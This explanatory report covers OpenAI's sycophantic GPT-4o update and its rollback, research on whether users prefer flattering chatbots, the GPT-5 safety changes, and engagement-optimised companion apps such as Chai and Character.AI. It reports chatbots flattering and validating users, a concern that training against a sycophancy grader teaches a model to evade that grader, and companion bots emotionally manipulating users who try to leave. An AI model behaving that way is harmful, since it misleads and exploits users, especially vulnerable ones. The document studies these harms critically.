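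OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

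OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers has some merit, because insiders often misjudge what users want, and a rule that let any uneasy tester stop a launch would block many good updates. But OpenAI could have acted on the testers' concerns without abandoning the update. It could have chosen another finalist, or asked the testers for examples of the behaviour that bothered them and counted how often it occurred in the A/B test. Neither account explains why the release could not wait for that check.

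### The rollback to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

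By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, by OpenAI's count.

The public found the fault within a weekend, partly because people could describe it in words and share examples, which a rating button does not allow. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have enjoyed the update or noticed nothing, so the A/B test may still have measured the average user's preference correctly.

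OpenAI restored GG, the version it had released in late March, and described its behaviour as "more balanced". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

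Later statements by OpenAI support the view that GG had a problem too. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for OpenAI's next major model, says that the company rolled back the update and also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. It adds that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training. The trouble had also begun before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

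GG was the live version of GPT-4o when OpenAI tested HH, the April update, so the control group was presumably using GG. The test would then have missed any sycophancy that the two versions shared. The rollback would not have removed that sycophancy either, because OpenAI undid only the latest update.

### Could user ratings have caught the fault?

Researchers have since tested whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own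 lives, over eight exchanges, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take one side or the other.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the endorsing model again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. These participants were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Many described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair", and users who mistake flattery for an honest opinion have no reason to press thumbs-down.

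The comparison was extreme, though. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have been avoiding condemnation rather than seeking praise. The researchers had no neutral version because, they explained, people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what participants said they would do, not whether anyone came back.

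In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to hold short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and to choose which they would most like to keep talking to. They made the neutral version by having a second model remove validating language from the replies. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. A thumbs-up does not show whether a user felt understood or found the advice useful.

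Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom talked to one of the three chatbots in 12 sessions. Those with the sycophantic version consistently rated their conversations as more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The trial also used topics where uncritical support could do harm, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use. Still, a company that looked only at ratings after each session would have picked the sycophantic version and missed the lower satisfaction with real-life interactions.

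In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite preference. They gave 1,510 people a series of decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, and let them discuss most of these with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported whatever the participant was leaning towards, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later conversation, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be supplying about as much flattery as users want.

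These results conflict less than they seem to, because each team made a different comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with condemnation, Ibrahim and colleagues compared endorsement with neutrality, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. OpenAI's test of HH against GG most resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison. Their evidence suggests that the extra flattery should have slightly hurt HH, but HH beat GG.

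One explanation is that people enjoy extra flattery more when they talk about themselves than when they estimate a tax bill. Another is that HH won because of its other improvements, despite the flattery. OpenAI could not tell from the A/B test which explanation was right, because it had combined all the changes in one model. In either case, user ratings would not have revealed the problem. Users who liked the flattery would have rated the model higher for it, and the other improvements would have outweighed any mild dislike.

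A thumbs-up button records only a user's immediate preference, so asking a different question might help a little. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants compared a model's original answers with answers from a retrained version. They preferred the originals when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

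### OpenAI's commitments

In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to let more users try models before release, and to give people more control over ChatGPT's personality. It did not mention the A/B test or the testers' doubts. Willison had called the statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the post-mortem that followed, in which OpenAI made more specific commitments:

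- It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking one.
- It would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and improve its offline evaluations, its A/B tests and its checks against the Model Spec.
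- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals matters most because it reverses the reasoning behind the April decision. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH despite its good results with users. But OpenAI did not specify who could block a launch or how serious a concern had to be, and it did not promise to publish the results of its sycophancy evaluations. Outsiders can easily check whether the company announces its updates, but have little way to check whether it heeds its testers' concerns.

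### Sycophancy results since the rollback

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. The standard GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

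Those A/B results suggest that experiments on users were not the problem in April. Once OpenAI could grade replies for sycophancy, it could count sycophantic replies in an ordinary A/B test without relying on users to notice or dislike them.

However, the scores may understate GPT-5's sycophancy, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training the model. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. OpenAI did not say whether a separate grader produced the published results, and it named no score that would have stopped the launch.

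Outside measurements show less improvement across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones available in September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. These results suggest that sycophancy remains normal, but they do not contradict OpenAI's figures, which compare only its own models and use a different definition.

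OpenAI gave sycophancy less prominence in its 2026 system cards. The GPT-5 card had a section on it among the main safety evaluations, but the corresponding chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026) have no such section. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI did simulate long conversations to test for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which sycophancy can worsen. The company may still score its models for sycophancy internally, but readers of those chapters cannot tell whether the scores have continued to fall.

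OpenAI's offline testing has become more realistic. In a method called Deployment Simulation, the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Staff can then search the new answers for unexpected faults and estimate how common they would be after release. If OpenAI had done this with HH and graded the answers for flattery, it could have seen the change before any user did.

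OpenAI published forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, would produce disallowed content. It predicted that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, while disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI judged both changes unlikely to be noise. It released the model anyway because the absolute rate remained low and the model still met its safety bar. A significant increase in a measured harm therefore does not automatically block a launch at OpenAI, and staff still have to judge whether the increase matters.

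OpenAI has also become more open about small updates. It said that its release notes had given users too little information about its changes to GPT-4o. When it updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, OpenAI published a safety document with new evaluations, including its first dedicated tests of behaviour towards users under 18.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever held back a launch because of sycophancy or its testers' doubts. System cards describe released models, so a candidate rejected before launch would normally not appear in them.

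GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o then, but kept it available until February 13, 2026. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

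## ChatGPT after the release of the more cautious GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. It had trained the new model to flatter and validate users less, and some users missed the old one. Over the next year, their complaints and OpenAI's growth targets pressured the company to make ChatGPT warmer again. It did so, but kept and mostly strengthened its protections for people in distress.

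### How GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch post, quoted by Gizmodo, described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before killing himself in April, sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 responded badly in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

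User preferences still had some influence on GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when people switched models and which responses they preferred. The router only chose between the models, so this training could not make either of them more flattering.

Two outside groups compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was safer. One was made up of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than a generic referral to a crisis hotline. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The other group, a lab at the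 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that GPT-5 did significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI updated the default model again on October 3. Three weeks later, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. The table lists these estimates. It also shows how much less often the October model gave undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians, and what share of its replies followed OpenAI's guidelines in an automated test, compared with the August version of GPT-5.

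| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o (clinicians) | Replies within guidelines, August to October (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50% to 97% |

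Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The estimates depend heavily on how OpenAI defines and detects distress, and they include some false alarms. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people with these conditions also use it for other reasons.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's 0.07% covers people who showed possible symptoms in a given week.

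The automated test showed a much larger improvement than clinicians found. For psychosis and mania, the share of replies that broke the guidelines fell from 73% to 8% in the automated test, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says handled emergencies worse than the August GPT-5. The two tests are not directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to grade it. This may also affect its sycophancy scores. The clinicians' judgments were also uncertain, since they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies.

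OpenAI filled both tests with difficult conversations, so the low August scores do not mean that most distressed users got bad replies. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, the October update cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% each for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

### Complaints that the model was cold

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o without warning. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI announced just over 24 hours later that it would bring the old model back, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. Only paying subscribers regained access. Altman said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it.

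Altman told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout" and had not considered how attached some people were to particular models. He said people in such relationships were "a very small percentage" of users. OpenAI's later estimate of 0.15% supports that, but ChatGPT has so many users that this share can be more than a million people.

Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 itself warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would now say things like "good question" and "great start" more often, and OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Tangermann's headline called the change "more sycophantic". Both descriptions are defensible. Praising a question is mild flattery, but it is far less dangerous than endorsing a delusion, and OpenAI's tests may have measured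 only the more serious kind.

OpenAI also let users choose ChatGPT's personality. GPT-5 launched with four presets, which Fortune (2025) listed as "cynic", "robot", "listener" and "nerd". In a statement quoted by Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI said that all four met or exceeded its internal bar for reducing sycophancy. By November the choices included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was.

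Such settings let OpenAI satisfy people who want a friendlier chatbot without changing it for everyone. If every preset must pass the same sycophancy test, users can change the chatbot's tone but can't turn off the protection. The weakness is that the people most attached to a warm chatbot are also the most likely to choose one.

### The October "Code Orange"

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

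This is unusually direct evidence that an OpenAI executive saw a safety choice as a commercial problem. But the employees did not report that Turley told anyone to reverse that choice. A company can raise daily use in other ways, and Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, wanted to improve speed and reliability and help people discover existing features. OpenAI also published its distress figures in the same month, so it was improving some protections while it looked for growth.

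OpenAI says it seeks "healthy engagement" and that people's return to ChatGPT shows they find it useful. In its August post, it had written, "Our goal isn’t to hold people’s attention", and said it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. A goal for daily active users fits the wording of that statement, because each user counts once a day no matter how long they spend on ChatGPT.

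The metric is therefore a poor measure of whether engagement is healthy. OpenAI's own research with MIT gave it reason to look at heavy use separately. In late 2024, researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited another 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harms people, since those who are lonely or unwell may simply talk to chatbots more, but it weakens the argument that people who return often must be benefiting.

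### The December "code red"

On December 1, Altman sent staff another memo, this time declaring a "code red". Sources told Bloomberg that he had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other projects (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The delayed projects included advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*.

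In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quoted Altman's instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They explained that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals, and that such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman's example of success was to be "at the top of things like LM arena", a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI there.

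Schechner and colleagues also described how OpenAI had used these signals before. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model said early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, it did far better than expected. The method also increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates.

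This account suggests that user preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It also helps explain the memo. The reporters wrote that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from the increase in use. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

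Altman may have meant something harmless, since "better use" of feedback could include filtering out votes for flattery. Targeting LM Arena is more worrying, because people who vote there see only a brief exchange and cannot judge how a model affects someone over weeks of conversation. Altman also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and can lead it to mirror a user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this made some people's mental health problems worse.

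According to the same article, executives facing competitive pressure overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The reporters did not say that these employees were worried about safety. They reported that OpenAI had declared an earlier "code orange" in the spring, when it put more resources into understanding and reducing sycophancy. In October the company declared another code orange to speed up growth.

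The memo did not bring back GPT-4o's manner, at least not quickly. In February 2026, people who loved the old model were still complaining that GPT-5.2 was cold, partly because of guardrails that detected possible health problems and discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI later reduced what it called "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Such phrasing tempts people to ask for more, so reducing it could shorten conversations. But the phrasing also annoyed users, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to reduce it.

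### The retirement of GPT-4o

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be about 800,000.

Both figures understate how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o, because OpenAI had limited it to paying subscribers and made another model the default. Its remaining users were devoted to it. They sent thousands of messages to a live podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some tried to build their own copies using OpenAI's API. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as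 they would for a friend.

Usage metrics worked in favour of the safer model. Altman had said in August that usage would help determine when GPT-4o went, and once few people used it, OpenAI could withdraw its most sycophantic model with little disruption. The delay still carried a risk, because for six months after OpenAI had a safer default, the people most attached to GPT-4o could pay to keep talking to it. OpenAI reduced this risk by moving sensitive conversations on other models to safer ones.

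### The planned adult mode

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of its restrictions, including by letting verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had not told OpenAI's staff before announcing this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation.

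OpenAI had faced the question in 2020, when its technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI parted ways with Replika and in 2021 banned developers from using its models for adult content. Altman's defence in 2025 resembled the earlier argument for letting adults choose. He wrote that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

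OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. When it briefed the council in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member warned that OpenAI could end up creating a "sexy suicide coach".

They had reason to be concerned about minors, because OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million could have passed as adults. OpenAI postponed the launch but said that adult mode was still coming.

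In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely, after employees and investors also raised concerns about its effect on society. The company wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. It had already delayed the launch twice. It also shut down its video app, Sora, that week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), so it may have shelved the plan partly to drop side projects. By September there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

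OpenAI kept promising adult mode after January despite the council's unanimous vote against it, and dropped the plan only when employees and investors also objected. Cancelling the plan was easier than withdrawing GPT-4o had been, because nobody was using adult mode yet, so no usage metric could fall.

### Which protections lasted

OpenAI's most durable protections are ones that most users never notice. The company kept rerouting sensitive conversations, began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania make up about 0.01% of the total, so better responses to them hardly affect the average user. Even if those responses drove away everyone who showed such signs, ChatGPT would lose 0.07% of its weekly users, which is small compared with a 5% growth target. Rare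 harms are difficult to detect in an A/B test, but protections against them may also reduce engagement only slightly, because few users encounter them.

OpenAI found some evidence that safety features need not put users off when it tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. Safety features can still annoy users, as the complaints about GPT-5.2's guardrails show, and a system that wrongly flags healthy people will annoy some of them.

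Break reminders, which OpenAI introduced in early August 2025, also lasted at least until late October, when the company again listed them among its protections. OpenAI called them "gentle" and said they appear during long sessions, but it did not say how long a session must be or whether anyone stops as a result. A reminder that people can easily ignore probably does little to reduce use and may do equally little to protect them.

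The default model's reserved tone proved harder to keep, because every user encounters it in every conversation. OpenAI made the tone warmer within weeks and then let users adjust the warmth themselves. It is unclear how much protection users lost. In OpenAI's tests, the model remained far less sycophantic than GPT-4o. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that a journalist tried five ways to make it flatter him in 2026, and that the results did not support users' complaints that it was as bad as ever.

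OpenAI has moved from optional towards automatic protections for teenagers. In September 2025 it gave parents tools such as Quiet Hours, which block access at set times, and parents who linked their accounts could get an alert if a child seemed to be planning self-harm. These tools protect only children whose parents set them up. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for every user it can identify as under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and does not suggest that it has feelings. OpenAI also extended the parental alerts to eating disorders.

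In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argued that the launch proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for adults but chooses not to. Adults can reasonably expect more freedom than 13-year-olds, for instance to write violent fiction. It is harder to see why a chatbot should imply that it has feelings for an adult, given how many users OpenAI counts as unusually attached.

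The teen version may also protect its users less than OpenAI intended. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, which had taken part in the favourable comparison of GPT-5 a year earlier, tested it and found that promised guardrails did not work. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group said the product had failed in five key areas and called it an "unacceptable risk".

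## Companion chatbots and limits on teenage users

Companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI sell conversation itself, with a chatbot that plays a friend, a lover or a fictional character, whereas people mostly use ChatGPT to get something done. A safety feature that shortens conversations therefore takes away part of what these companies sell. Chai ran experiments explicitly aimed at increasing engagement and published the results in 2023. Character.AI, by contrast, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025.

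### Replika's parting from OpenAI

OpenAI encountered the risks of companion chatbots before ChatGPT existed, because Replika ran on its technology. Replika boomed during the pandemic and began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who thought the arrangement with Replika was risky, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

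Krueger found the problem by asking the model questions, without experimenting on users. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika stopped working together after her tests, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report which company ended the arrangement or whether the tests were the reason. OpenAI lost one customer, whereas a companion company that acted on the same concerns would have had to restrict its own users.

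### How Chai trained its chatbots for engagement

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how Chai taught its software to prefer replies that kept people talking. The method had three steps:

1. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot's reply, and labelled the replies automatically. In the most successful version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages and did not press the button that asks for a different reply.
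2. They trained a small language model, called a reward model, to read the recent conversation and estimate the chance that a given reply would count as engaging.
3. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four possible replies each time, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

Nobody had to judge whether a reply was kind, true or wise, which the researchers presented as an advantage because paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive.

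Chai then ran two kinds of A/B test, each comparing the same chatbot with and without a reward model. Short tests, usually of 12 hours, measured how many messages a user sent per session. Longer tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users and measured retention, the share who came back on the 30th day. One 30-day test compared three reward models:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
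|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would have come back without a reward model, a 30% gain means that 13% did. For conversation length, the paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its detailed results is about 54%, from a test that also switched to a different chatbot.

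At Chai, the reward model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. The company kept more users by avoiding replies that they would ask to replace, a mild form of complaint, than by prolonging chats. Maximising conversation length could therefore be a mistake even for a company with purely commercial aims.

Chai's metrics were conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and retention, none of which measures harm. Irvine and colleagues argued that engagement and entertainment are the critical qualities of a social chatbot. That is reasonable for most users, but someone who talks all night because they are in crisis raises the average conversation length as much as someone who talks all night because they are enjoying an adventure story.

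The experiments are old, and Chai's chatbot used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model far weaker than current chatbots, so the gains may not be the same size today. The researchers described choosing among finished replies as a first step towards training the chatbot itself on the same signal. OpenAI later did something similar when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an August 2025 letter, 44 attorneys general warned companies including Chai, Character.AI, Replika, Meta and xAI about harm to children (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

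### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A companion app can try to prolong a conversation when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest ones.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai, averaging 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced no manipulative replies.

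To test whether such replies work, the researchers designed a chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes, then send it a goodbye message. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
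| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the polite one. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed the conversation, and many answered out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

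These participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than users who need to leave. Even so, under Chai's engagement metric of two further messages, the hint about one more thing would on average count as a success and the polite goodbye as a failure. A reward model trained on enough such cases could learn to score the hint higher without anyone at the company intending it.

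That is an inference, because De Freitas and colleagues did not see how the companies had trained or tested the apps. The chatbots could also have learned clinging behaviour from romantic fiction, or from the characters that users wrote. Chai, whose engagement training is public, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five, which counts against a simple link between the two.

In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured retention after 30 days might therefore reject some replies that looked excellent after 12 hours.

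### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and share them with other users. The company described the app as safe for users aged 13 and over, and it was very popular with children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that Futurism's reporters soon found chatbots on the app devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

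In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) accused the industry of intentionally designing chatbots to hook children through constant validation, humanlike mannerisms and encouragement to keep talking. She did not point to a launch decision of the kind Chai documented. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in early 2026.

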